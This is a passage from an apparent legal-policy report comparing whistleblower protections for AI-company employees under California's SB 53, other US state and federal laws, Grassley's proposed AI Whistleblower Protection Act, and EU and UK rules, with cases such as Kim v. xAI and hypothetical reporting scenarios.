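SB 53 expressly allows employees outside its own definition to use section 1102.5 to report violations of SB 53. For example, an accountant who learns that a large developer has ignored its published framework can report the breach to the Attorney General. But she can't rely on section 1102.5 if the developer fully complies with a weak framework and releases something dangerous.

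Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, and its owner, SpaceX, shows how hard it was to use the general statute before SB 53. Kim sued on 9 June 2026. According to *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), by his law firm, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, he joined xAI in April 2024 and later led its research tools. He says he repeatedly warned colleagues and his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, that Grok might help users make bombs or biological weapons. In July 2025 he proposed strengthening biological-risk tests and training the model to refuse dangerous questions. He also studied whether Grok treated racial groups differently, working with xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks.

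Kim alleges that Ba called AI safety "useless" and fired him on 15 September 2025, the week he was due to present his concerns to the company's leaders. He also alleges that Ba made and then withdrew a series of false accusations at the dismissal meeting. If Kim can prove that the accusations kept changing, it would help his case considerably, because employers with a genuine reason for a dismissal seldom need to keep changing it. But the complaint gives only Kim's side. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported the suit two days after he filed it.

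Kim relies on section 1102.5 rather than SB 53, which had not yet been signed when he lost his job. He must therefore link his safety warnings to existing laws. His lawyers argue, for example, that Grok could break weapons laws by giving instructions to users whom xAI had reason to know were planning violence. A court might well find that an engineer could reasonably have believed this, but the argument is more strained than the claim that xAI released a dangerous product. Kim also alleges that Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid testing required by the European Union, but a breach of European rules isn't enough by itself because section 1102.5 refers only to American law.

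Kim also invokes section 98.6 of the Labor Code. Since 2024, that section has created a presumption of retaliation, which the employer must rebut, when an employer penalises someone within 90 days of protected activity. Kim says he was still raising his concerns in September, so the presumption could help him if the court accepts that raising them was protected.

### Pretext and the contributing-factor test

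Legal protection for a report doesn't help an employee who can't connect the report to her dismissal. The company usually gives a lawful reason, which may be true, false or true but incomplete. The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, the OpenAI executive who opposed "adult mode", is an example. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by Mint as *OpenAI executive who opposed ‘adult mode’ fired for sexual discrimination*.

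Beiermeister was the vice-president in charge of the team that writes the rules for using OpenAI's products. The company planned to let adults create erotic content in ChatGPT, which Sam Altman defended as part of treating "adult users like adults". According to people familiar with her remarks, she told colleagues that the feature might harm users. She also thought that OpenAI's safeguards against child exploitation content were too weak and that the company couldn't adequately keep adult material away from teenagers. Several other employees had concerns about the launch, and members of OpenAI's advisory council on well-being opposed it.

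OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence, and told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said she had made valuable contributions and that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. The public evidence doesn't establish whose account is right. If the discrimination happened, the company had a serious reason to dismiss her, whatever she thought of adult mode.

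Suppose her objections were protected and she sued. Under the strictest common test, she would have to prove that OpenAI would have kept her if she had never objected. That is very difficult when the company has another plausible reason for dismissing her. Under the contributing-factor test, which both SB 53 and section 1102.5 use, she would first have to show only that her objections more likely than not played some part in the decision. She could succeed even if the discrimination complaint was genuine and carried more weight.

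OpenAI would then have to prove by "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard well above the balance of probabilities, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. The company could meet this standard with a dated complaint from the male colleague, a careful investigation and records showing that it had fired other executives for similar conduct. The defence would be much harder if the investigation began the morning after she objected to adult mode, or if another executive had received a milder penalty for similar conduct.

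The contributing-factor test makes pretext less important, though proving that the employer gave a false reason still helps an employee. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court held that employees suing under section 1102.5 don't have to prove pretext. The employee in that case was a paint salesman who had reported a scheme to mistint slow-selling paint. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employee using the contributing-factor test under a federal fraud law doesn't have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

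The law may not protect Beiermeister's objections, which would be a more basic obstacle than the difficulty of proving retaliation that Sayidali and colleagues stress. Erotic chatbots fall far below SB 53's catastrophic threshold. Under section 1102.5, she would have to show that she reasonably believed OpenAI was breaking a law, perhaps one on child exploitation material, and that she told someone with authority rather than just her colleagues. A general objection that a product will harm users, however sensible, would probably not be enough. She does not appear to have sued.

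### New York and Illinois

New York's main AI safety statute, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and leaves whistleblower protection to the state's existing employment law. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects reports of lawbreaking and of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It has no 50-person threshold and covers current and former employees, as well as many independent contractors, in any job.

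The New York statute protects reports to a supervisor or a public body, but not disclosures to a newspaper or a private evaluator. Before going to a public body, an employee must usually make a good-faith effort to tell her employer, unless she has a strong reason not to, such as a fear that the employer will destroy evidence. The statute protects most AI workers much better than SB 53 does. For example, a contractor who tests models for biological risks would be protected in New York for reporting a danger that might kill ten people, but would have no claim under SB 53 in California.

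Since January 2025 the Illinois Whistleblower Act has protected good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety, made to a supervisor or a government agency. Employees in Illinois therefore don't depend on SB 315, the state's frontier AI measure, for similar protection. Sayidali and colleagues overlook this change when they name New York as the only exception to the states' focus on lawbreaking. Neither state's law is likely to help a researcher who lives and works in San Francisco.

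### Fraud on investors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies and their consolidated subsidiaries when they report suspected mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a breach of SEC rules, to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. It does not protect reports to journalists. The federal appeals court for California and other western states confirmed this in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a case brought by two auditors whom Boeing had fired for talking to a newspaper.

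The act has covered Anthropic's staff since the company listed on the stock market in November 2026. An Anthropic employee who thinks the company has misled shareholders about a model's dangers can now complain to her manager and claim federal protection if the company retaliates. Employees of Google and Meta already had this right because both companies are publicly traded. When Kim sued in June, SpaceX was planning a listing, which would extend the right to xAI's staff.

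The listing gives Anthropic's safety researchers limited protection because the act concerns fraud rather than danger. If Anthropic honestly warned its shareholders that a model might help someone build a weapon and then released the model, an employee who objected to the release would not be reporting fraud. But public companies must publish far more about their risks and operations than private ones, and employees may be able to report any inaccurate statement about safety in those documents.

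The Dodd-Frank Act covers private companies too. It protects an employee against retaliation only if she reported to the SEC before the company punished her, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). An employee who tells her manager and goes to the SEC only after being fired is not protected under Dodd-Frank, although Sarbanes-Oxley may protect her report to the manager if the company is public.

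Under Dodd-Frank, the SEC also pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties their tips lead to, if those penalties exceed $1 million. Between 2012 and mid-2025 it awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, according to Bullock and Arnold. No comparable reward exists for a researcher who reveals that a model is dangerous but has no evidence that investors were deceived.

### Trade secrets and collective action

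An employee who keeps her job may still face a lawsuit over what she disclosed. A federal provision, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), gives her immunity under federal and state trade-secret law if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include trade secrets in a court filing if she files it under seal. The immunity also covers contractors and consultants, whom SB 53 leaves out.

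The provision makes it much safer to talk to a lawyer first, but it doesn't excuse an employee who gained access to files illegally or protect her from being fired. Nor does it cover a report of danger if she suspects no breach of law. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had removed boxes of documents and given them to his lawyer. A federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because he had not yet shown that he took them solely to report wrongdoing. An employee who copies everything "just in case" takes a similar risk.

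The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together to improve their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. Unusually, it also protects some appeals to the press and the public. If several OpenAI researchers jointly asked the company for clear rules on when they could talk to outside evaluators, and then told a reporter about the request, they might be protected, because unclear rules expose them to dismissal. Their position would be weaker if they campaigned against a model design because it endangered the public. Courts have also allowed employers to dismiss workers who attack a product without linking their criticism to a dispute about their own working conditions.

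The act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgment to hire, discipline or direct other staff. In 2024 a labour board judge rejected a claim by Yao Yue, an engineering manager at X, for this reason. X had fired her in 2022 shortly after she posted "Don't resign, let him fire you", referring to Elon Musk. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s X Sues Former Engineer Alleging Trade Secret Theft* also reports that X later accused her of copying six million lines of source code to start her own business. The exclusion is a particular problem in AI companies, where experienced researchers often lead small teams. Kim oversaw staff at xAI, so he would probably count as a supervisor too.

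### Burdens, remedies and deadlines

The time limits vary widely. If a dismissed employee spends seven months negotiating with her employer, two of her federal claims may expire in that time.

| Law | What the employee must show about motive | What she can win | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Her report was a contributing factor | Court orders and lawyers' fees; other state remedies remain available | None stated; probably three years |
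| California section 1102.5 | Her report was a contributing factor | Damages, lawyers' fees and a penalty of up to $10,000 | Three years to sue |
| New York section 740 | The employer acted because of her report | Reinstatement, back pay, lawyers' fees and sometimes punitive damages | Two years |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Her report was a contributing factor | Reinstatement, back pay with interest and lawyers' fees | 180 days to complain to the Labor Department |
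| Dodd-Frank | The employer acted because of her report to the SEC | Reinstatement, double back pay and lawyers' fees | Usually six years, never more than ten |
| National Labor Relations Act | Collective action was a motivating factor | Reinstatement and back pay, through the labour board | Six months |

The table omits the trade-secret immunity because it is a defence, which an employee needs only if someone sues or prosecutes her. Many employment contracts require disputes to go to private arbitration, where the public may learn little about the evidence. Sarbanes-Oxley forbids employers to require arbitration before a dispute arises, but SB 53 has no such rule.

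If the act covers them, the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 would have until about the end of March 2027 to file a labour board charge. They would have much longer under the Californian statutes.

### One concern, four recipients

Suppose a risk researcher at a large frontier developer in California finds that a new model gives expert-level help with making a deadly pathogen, far beyond anything publicly available. The company has already given the model to customers without a safeguard that its published framework requires before release. She reasonably believes that the model could contribute to hundreds of deaths. She acts alone and takes this concern, along with some confidential test results, to one of four people.

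| Recipient | SB 53 | Section 1102.5 | Trade-secret immunity | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected: he has authority over her | Protected: she reports a breach of SB 53 | Hardly needed, as the secret stays inside the company | Protected |
| The Attorney General | Protected: a listed recipient | Protected, though the trade-secret exception may cause trouble | Applies if she reports in confidence and solely to expose a suspected violation | Protected |
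| A third-party evaluator | Not a listed recipient | Neither a government agency nor a colleague | Does not apply | Not protected |
| A journalist | Not a listed recipient | Not a government agency | Does not apply | Not protected |

Small changes in the facts alter these results. If the company had followed its framework exactly, the danger alone would still support a claim under SB 53, but section 1102.5 and the trade-secret immunity would help only if she suspected some other breach of law. If she were a marketing employee, SB 53 wouldn't cover her, and she would have to rely on section 1102.5 and the company's breach of its framework. Neither statute would protect her if she were a contractor, although she could still use the trade-secret immunity when reporting the suspected breach to the Attorney General.

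Disclosure to an evaluator is the hardest case in practice, because companies increasingly invite evaluators in and ask staff to help them. If the researcher's employer had authorised the conversation, she would have a good defence against a claim that she broke her contract, but her disclosure still wouldn't be legally protected. Her employer could withdraw its permission or decide that she had said too much, and under at-will employment it could dismiss her without proving either point.

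She would have a stronger case if she had told her manager first. That report would stay protected even though she later spoke to the evaluator. If she showed that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her for the conversation with the evaluator alone.

Of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak might make a similar argument, because both had raised concerns inside the company. Each would first have to show that his internal warning met SB 53's conditions, and it is uncertain whether a design that is harder to monitor poses a sufficiently specific danger. If a court accepted that it did, OpenAI would have to produce the evidence about the dismissals that it has so far kept private.

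## Wider protection: the federal bill and the European Union's rules

Current American law gives little protection to a contractor in California who warns of a danger that breaks no law, or to a software engineer whose job isn't safety. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would help both of them anywhere in the United States, but Congress has not passed it. In August 2026, the European Union extended its general whistleblower rules to cover breaches of its AI law. Those rules are broader than the American bill in most respects, but they protect people who work in Europe, and most frontier developers employ their safety staff in California.

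### What an employee could report

The U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. It has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it would cover a radiographer at a hospital that uses AI to read scans as well as an accountant at OpenAI. Its definition of AI covers almost any machine-learning system except common products that contain AI, such as word processors.

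A covered person could report an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a security lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or otherwise. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about spies stealing OpenAI's weights fits this definition well. But he took it to the board, and the bill protects internal reports only if they go to a supervisor or to someone "working for the employer" who can deal with the problem. His lawyer would have to argue that an outside director works for the company. The definition doesn't cover a model that escapes its developer's control, because nobody has acquired it, and it probably doesn't cover a safeguard that users can easily bypass.

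Those dangers would have to count as an "AI violation", which means either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The second part matters most to safety researchers, because it covers lawful conduct and doesn't require them to estimate how many people might die. The employee would not have to prove that a violation happened. CITP describes the test as good faith, but the bill is somewhat stricter because it requires a reasonable belief, not just a sincere one.

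Outside the company, she could go to the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. The bill also protects people who testify or help in an official investigation. Like California's SB 53, it omits journalists and third-party evaluators. But it may include state agencies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the fraud statute for public companies, refers to a "federal" regulatory or law enforcement agency, and Grassley's bill leaves out that word. A court could reasonably conclude that a report to California's Attorney General counts.

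### Complaints, courts and remedies

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days, and the delay isn't due to her bad faith, she could sue in federal district court and have a jury decide the case. The bill's procedure comes from an aviation whistleblower statute, as does its contributing-factor test, which SB 53 also uses.

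Under Grassley's bill, an employee must complain to the Labor Department before she can sue. Legal 500 says the bill gives whistleblowers six years to file a claim, but that limit applies only to lawsuits. The bill borrows its complaint procedure from the aviation statute, which allows 90 days. Sarbanes-Oxley borrows the same procedure but now sets its own limit of 180 days, which Grassley's bill does not do. An employee who spent four months negotiating with her former employer might therefore lose her claim before filing anything.

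The time limit for lawsuits is unclear too. The bill bars a suit filed more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after the employee learned the relevant facts. Read literally, this means she loses the right to sue when the first of these limits expires. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a think tank, assume in their analysis of the bill that the later date counts. They are probably right about what Congress would intend, because the bill also sets an absolute limit of ten years, which would have no purpose if every claim expired after six.

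An employee who wins would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force her into private arbitration first. The arbitration rule would be a considerable improvement on SB 53.

### The amendments of July 2026

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the analysis from AIWI and CARMA, but propose many changes. Their most persuasive criticism is of the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". No other federal whistleblower statute contains it, and an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response it had made, even a cosmetic one. They say that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response. This slightly overstates the problem, since she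 would need only a reasonable belief in each. The phrase also creates a timing problem. Suppose a tester tells her manager on Monday that a model can help to make a pathogen, and he fires her on Tuesday. The company has hardly had time to respond inadequately, so the bill may not protect her first warning, which is the most useful one. Deleting the phrase would solve this with little downside.

Another amendment concerns evaluators. A METR employee who tests an OpenAI model doesn't work for OpenAI, and as Gitau and colleagues point out, the bill does not prohibit OpenAI from retaliating against her. The gap is narrower than they suggest, because the bill doesn't require the reported violation to be the employer's own. If she told a federal agency about OpenAI's conduct and METR fired her for it, she could bring a claim against METR. But OpenAI could still end METR's access, or make her removal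 a condition of continuing it.

They would therefore cover anyone a company has given access to a non-public system or safety information under a written agreement, and would let that person go directly to court. They cite *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), in which the U.S. Supreme Court extended Sarbanes-Oxley to the employees of a public company's contractors. The precedent only partly helps, because the employees in that case complained of retaliation by the contractor that employed them. Protecting an evaluator from the developer would be a bigger step, and courts would have to decide whether a developer that ends a voluntary arrangement is retaliating or simply no longer wants to continue it.

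The bill's protection for reporting breaches of law is also limited to federal law, although most American rules for frontier developers come from the states. A researcher who reported that her employer had broken SB 53 by ignoring its safety framework would also have to show a substantial danger. Gitau and colleagues would add state laws on AI and name state regulators as recipients of reports. They would also protect employees who help a colleague to report or who refuse an order they reasonably believe to be illegal.

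Many of the remaining proposals concern the cost of speaking up, especially for people with shares or visas:

| Subject | The bill as introduced | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Double back pay, without mentioning equity | Count equity as part of back pay |
| Timing | The employee must show a contributing factor | Presume retaliation if the penalty comes within 90 days of a report |
| Visas | No specific protection | Treat withdrawal of visa sponsorship as retaliation, with permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the complaint is pending |
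| Confidentiality agreements | The employee cannot waive her rights | Forbid agreements that discourage reports in the first place |
| While the case continues | No express provision for a court order | A temporary order on reasonable cause |
| Penalties | None apart from what the employee wins | Fines of up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue, and prison for some managers |

Equity matters because it makes up so much of a frontier researcher's pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures in which the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. If a court left equity out and doubled the rest, a dismissed engineer would get between 86 and 112 per cent of her usual pay. That would roughly replace a year's income, but it would not make up for shares that tripled in value after her dismissal. Gitau and colleagues think the present wording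 probably covers equity already, but they worry that senior staff won't take the risk while this is uncertain.

The visa amendment would help employees who may have to leave the country after a wrongful dismissal, before a court can hear their case. Protection would begin when the employee files a credible complaint, because it would come too late if it began only after she won. The amendment would be politically difficult because it would require the Department of Homeland Security to let her stay.

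A temporary order would not be entirely new. Under the aviation procedure, the Labor Department can already order an employer to take someone back once it finds reasonable cause, and the employer's objections don't suspend the order. But these orders have been hard to enforce. In *Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies* (2006), the federal appeals court in New York set aside a ruling that enforced one under Sarbanes-Oxley. A clear power for the courts would therefore still be useful.

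The criminal penalties are the weakest part of the package. Deliberate retaliation would carry up to a year in prison, or up to five years if it involved violence or if the victim had reported a substantial and specific danger. Almost every AI safety whistleblower reports such a danger, so the five-year maximum would usually apply. Gitau and colleagues expect few prosecutions and want the provision mainly as a deterrent. It could also deter managers from making justified dismissals, and it would give undecided senators an easy reason to oppose the whole bill.

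Finally, Gitau and colleagues would protect disclosures to the public, the press or the research community if official or internal reports had failed, would be futile or would lead to retaliation, or if the danger was serious and imminent. They call protection for direct disclosure to the public unprecedented in the United States, which is true for most private employees. Federal employees, however, already have it for information that is neither classified nor barred from release by statute. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter that the government was cutting security on flights during a hijacking alert. For safety researchers, protection for disclosures to the research community may matter more than protection for disclosures to the press, because it is the only proposed change that might cover a warning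 to an evaluator.

### The case against the bill

No employer or legislator appears to have published a detailed case against the bill. *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*, a June 2025 summary by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, described the bill as an attempt to close a growing gap in protection. But employers could object to the bill's text on several grounds.

One problem is the bill's breadth. Nearly every large company now uses AI, and the bill covers breaches of federal law that are merely "related to" its use. An applicant-screening tool that discriminates would qualify, so an ordinary employment dispute could become an AI whistleblower case with double back pay, which would be odd for a bill about frontier risks. Congress could prevent this by limiting the first part of the definition to laws about safety, security and fraud, while keeping the protection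 for reports of danger. Restricting the bill to companies above a computing threshold would be worse, because it would leave out the contractors and smaller firms that build and test parts of frontier systems.

A second objection is that the bill could expose company secrets. An employee could give details of a model's design to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, and the bill doesn't require her to do so in confidence. The Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in debate, so a company could do little if one read the details aloud. The risk is real but not new, because Sarbanes-Oxley has protected reports to members of Congress since 2002, including those from employees of Google and Microsoft. Requiring confidentiality for technical details would answer most of this objection.

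The bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, which could work against employees. A researcher who reports a danger that breaks no law may fall outside the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets. Her employer could then argue that handing over test results was itself unlawful, and that the bill therefore doesn't protect her. Congress could fix this by extending the immunity to every report the bill covers.

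Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI defended the narrow definition in California's SB 53 by arguing that underperforming employees might otherwise file safety complaints to save their jobs. That concern applies more to the federal bill, which far more people could use because it covers every employee and contractor. However, an employer could still defend a dismissal by documenting a genuine reason for it. Encode AI was itself among the 22 groups that, according to Senator Grassley's office, wrote to support the federal bill. Its two positions are compatible if it accepted the narrower Californian law as a compromise.

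### Prospects in Congress

The bill has supporters in both parties. Senator Coons's office (2025) announced that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, had introduced the House version, H.R. 3460. By May 2026 the Senate version had three Republican and four Democratic sponsors, according to BillTrack50, a legislative database, but it had not advanced since the day Grassley introduced it. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but his bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, where he cannot schedule a vote.

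In late September 2026 Grassley tried to avoid the committee by asking for unanimous consent, a procedure for passing a bill without a recorded vote. A single senator's objection is enough to stop it, as IBTimes UK's *Senate Republicans Ignore White House Plea to Block Epstein Files Bill* (2026) explains in a report on another bill. Legal 500 mentions Grassley's attempt without naming anyone who objected, and the bill was still pending on 5 November. Outsiders can therefore infer little from the attempt about how many senators oppose the bill.

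The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed expires then. Unless the sponsors can attach the text to a larger bill in December, they will have to introduce it again under a new number in the next Congress. Democrats won majorities in that Congress of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Bernie Sanders is expected to take over the committee that has held the bill, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

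This probably improves the bill's chances, though Sanders has made no public promise about it. The greater risk may be that whistleblower protection becomes one part of a much larger bill. A spokeswoman for Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December, promised "comprehensive legislation" on AI. Whistleblower protection would have a better chance of reaching a vote as part of a comprehensive bill, but disputes over other parts could delay it for years.

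The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan developed as part of a wider AI package, shows how that might happen. It would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the package would also override state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November.

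The order in which Congress acts could matter a good deal to whistleblowers. If Congress overrode SB 53's safety duties and passed nothing on retaliation, employees in California could no longer rely on breaches of those duties under the state's general whistleblower statute. SB 53's own whistleblower chapter might survive, because a court could treat it as employment law and keep it in force. If Congress passed both bills, whistleblowers would be much better off. The new safety duties would be federal law, so Grassley's bill would protect anyone who reported a breach of them, and the proposed amendment on state laws would matter less.

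### The European Union's Directive

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive sets minimum rules that each member state must write into its own law. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied the Directive to reports of breaches of the Act.

The Directive protects far more people than either SB 53 or Grassley's bill. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, job applicants and people who work for a company's suppliers. An evaluator whose firm tests a model under contract would normally qualify, a protection that Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add. An unpaid tester with no working relationship to the developer probably would not qualify.

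The Directive covers breaches of law rather than dangers, but this matters less than it would in the United States, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A company that knows its model can help make a pathogen and releases it without addressing the problem is probably breaking the law. Conduct that follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose also counts as a breach. To be protected, an employee needs reasonable grounds to believe her information is true.

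An employee may report inside the company or go straight to an official body. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and tell the employee within three months what they have done about it. Official bodies have similar deadlines but may take six months where the case justifies it. The employee may go public if she has reported to an official body and it has failed to act in time. She may go public at once if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or that an official report would lead to retaliation or be unlikely to succeed, for example because someone may destroy evidence.

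The rule on proof is the Directive's greatest advantage for an employee. Once she shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the law presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it acted on duly justified grounds. Under Grassley's bill, she would first have to connect the report to the penalty. If the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 had worked in Dublin and one of them had made a qualifying report, the company could not have won in court without disclosing its reasons at the start, though those reasons might well have been good.

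The Directive also protects an employee who reveals trade secrets, if she had reasonable grounds to think this was necessary to expose the breach. She would still be liable for any separate crime she committed to get the information, such as hacking into a colleague's account.

### Facilitators, the AI Office and national gaps

A facilitator is a person who helps a whistleblower to report in a work-related context, and whose help should be confidential. A colleague who checks a researcher's calculations before she reports, or a trade union representative who advises her, has the same protection from retaliation as she does. American law has no general equivalent, and the amendment on helping a colleague would provide only part of one. The definition is less useful to outside organisations because it covers only individuals, and even a volunteer at a charity may struggle to show that he helped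 in a work-related context. France went further in 2022 by allowing non-profit organisations to be facilitators.

Reports about general-purpose models can go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises their developers. It opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions through an encrypted inbox. Gitau and colleagues call it the world's first whistleblowing channel specifically for AI, though two of them, Karl Koch and Abra Ganz, advised the office on it. For the tool's first eight months, Article 87 did not yet cover people who used it to report breaches of the AI Act. Since August 2026, a report to the AI Office has had the same status under the Directive as a report to a national authority.

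A whistleblower who reports anonymously to the AI Office may still be identified by their employer. If only six people have seen a test result, and the office asks the company about it, the company can probably guess who sent it. The whistleblower might do better to tell the office where the evidence is and let the office request it, since the office has the power to demand documents from developers.

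An employee whose employer retaliates has to rely on national law, which varies in quality. Member states had until December 2021 to apply the Directive, and most missed the deadline. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered five of them to pay penalties for the delay, including 34 million euros from Germany. In a 2024 review, the European Commission found shortcomings in several national laws, including in their conditions for protection and penalties for retaliation. Some countries also list the EU laws that their whistleblower statutes cover, and an old list may not include the AI Act. Article 87 of the Act applies directly in every member state, so an employee has a good argument that it fills the gap, but she might have to make that argument in court.

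The Commission's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models may have some influence outside Europe. According to the code, one sign of a healthy safety culture is that a developer doesn't retaliate against people who tell the authorities about systemic risks. The code isn't limited to staff in the EU, but it is voluntary, and a researcher in San Francisco could not sue her employer for ignoring it.

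### The United Kingdom

Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, left the EU before the Directive's deadline and uses its own Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998, which protects reports of danger to anyone's health or safety, even where nobody has broken the law. A worker can tell her employer, a lawyer or an official on a prescribed list, and in narrower circumstances a journalist or another outsider, if that is reasonable and she isn't acting for personal gain. The last route could cover a warning to an evaluator, which makes the British act more flexible than Grassley's bill. But the prescribed list divides responsibility among many regulators, none of which oversees AI as a whole, and the act generally excludes people who are genuinely self-employed. A dismissed worker who relies on the act must usually satisfy a tribunal that her report was the main reason for the dismissal,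 which is much harder than showing that it contributed. If she wants an order to keep her contract going until the hearing, she has only seven days to apply.

### The pathogen case again

In the earlier example for American law, a company releases a new model without a safeguard that its own framework requires, and one of its risk researchers then finds that the model gives expert help with a deadly pathogen. For Grassley's bill, she works in California, and for the Directive, she does the same job in Dublin and customers in the EU can use the model.

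| Recipient | Grassley's bill as introduced | The Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Probably protected, though the company may dispute that it had failed to respond | Protected |
| An official | Probably protected if she tells California's Attorney General; clearer if she tells a federal agency | Protected if she tells the AI Office |
| A third-party evaluator | Not protected | Not normally protected |
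| A journalist | Not protected | Protected if the danger is imminent or obvious, or if officials have failed to act |

The company's breach of its framework helps her less under the federal bill than under current California law, because the duty to follow it comes from state law. Under the bill, she would have to rely on the danger itself or argue that the company deceived its customers in violation of federal consumer law. Both arguments seem reasonable on these facts.

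In Dublin she would have a strong case for going straight to a newspaper, since customers already have the model and hundreds of people could die. She would still be wise to leave out details that someone could use to make the pathogen. Telling an evaluator is riskier, because a confidential conversation puts nothing in the public domain and so isn't a public disclosure. But if the company chose an outside organisation to run its internal reporting channel, as the Directive allows, a report to that organisation would count as an internal one.

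The researcher in California could also send her results to the AI Office, which could act on them if the company sells the model in Europe. But she would take most of the risk. Federal trade-secret immunity covers disclosures to US federal, state and local officials, not to the European Commission, and a Californian employer that dismissed her would answer mainly to American courts. She would be much safer taking the same evidence to California's Attorney General first.

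## Silence agreements, equity and company reporting channels

An employee may keep quiet about a danger because of a contract she signed, even if nobody has threatened her. AI companies ask new staff to accept confidentiality terms, and some have demanded broader promises from departing staff. The law stops companies from using these contracts to block most reports to the authorities, but gives much less protection to someone who wants to warn the public. Employees can also use their company's reporting channels, which have improved since 2024, though the company still controls them.

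### How contracts silence people

A confidentiality clause forbids an employee to reveal non-public information. If she breaks it, the company can sue her for damages or ask a court to stop her from saying more. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even criticism based on public facts. A former researcher could break one by testing a released chatbot and publishing alarming results. The company couldn't justify that restriction as protection for its trade secrets, because she would reveal none.

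Equity makes these promises much harder to refuse. Staff at private companies often depend on company-arranged sales, called tender offers, to turn their shares into cash. Sayidali and colleagues argue that control over these sales gives companies enormous leverage. A company could cancel a critic's shares, or let her keep them but exclude her from every sale. Exclusion might be harder to challenge in court, since she would still own the shares. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 should weaken this pressure on its staff, because they will be able to sell without the company's help once any initial trading restrictions end.

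Many contracts also send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Meta used an arbitration clause to bar Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, from promoting *Careless People*, her memoir criticising the company. The restriction was still in force when she appeared on stage in London in late 2025. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, she made a show of sealing her lips whenever the conversation came close to Facebook. Contracts can restrict what people tell the public much more easily than what they tell officials, and she had testified about the company to a Senate subcommittee in April that year.

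### Rule 21F-17 and reports to the authorities

SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted under the Dodd-Frank Act, forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities law violation to the SEC. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement against such a report breaks the rule. Sayidali and colleagues explain that imposing an agreement that would prevent such reports also breaks it, even if the agreement never silences anyone.

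The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 financial year. In one, J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over agreements that it had asked customers, rather than employees, to sign. The rule also applies to private companies such as OpenAI. But it covers only communication with the SEC about securities law, so a lifelong ban on criticising a company in public doesn't break the rule if people remain free to contact the SEC.

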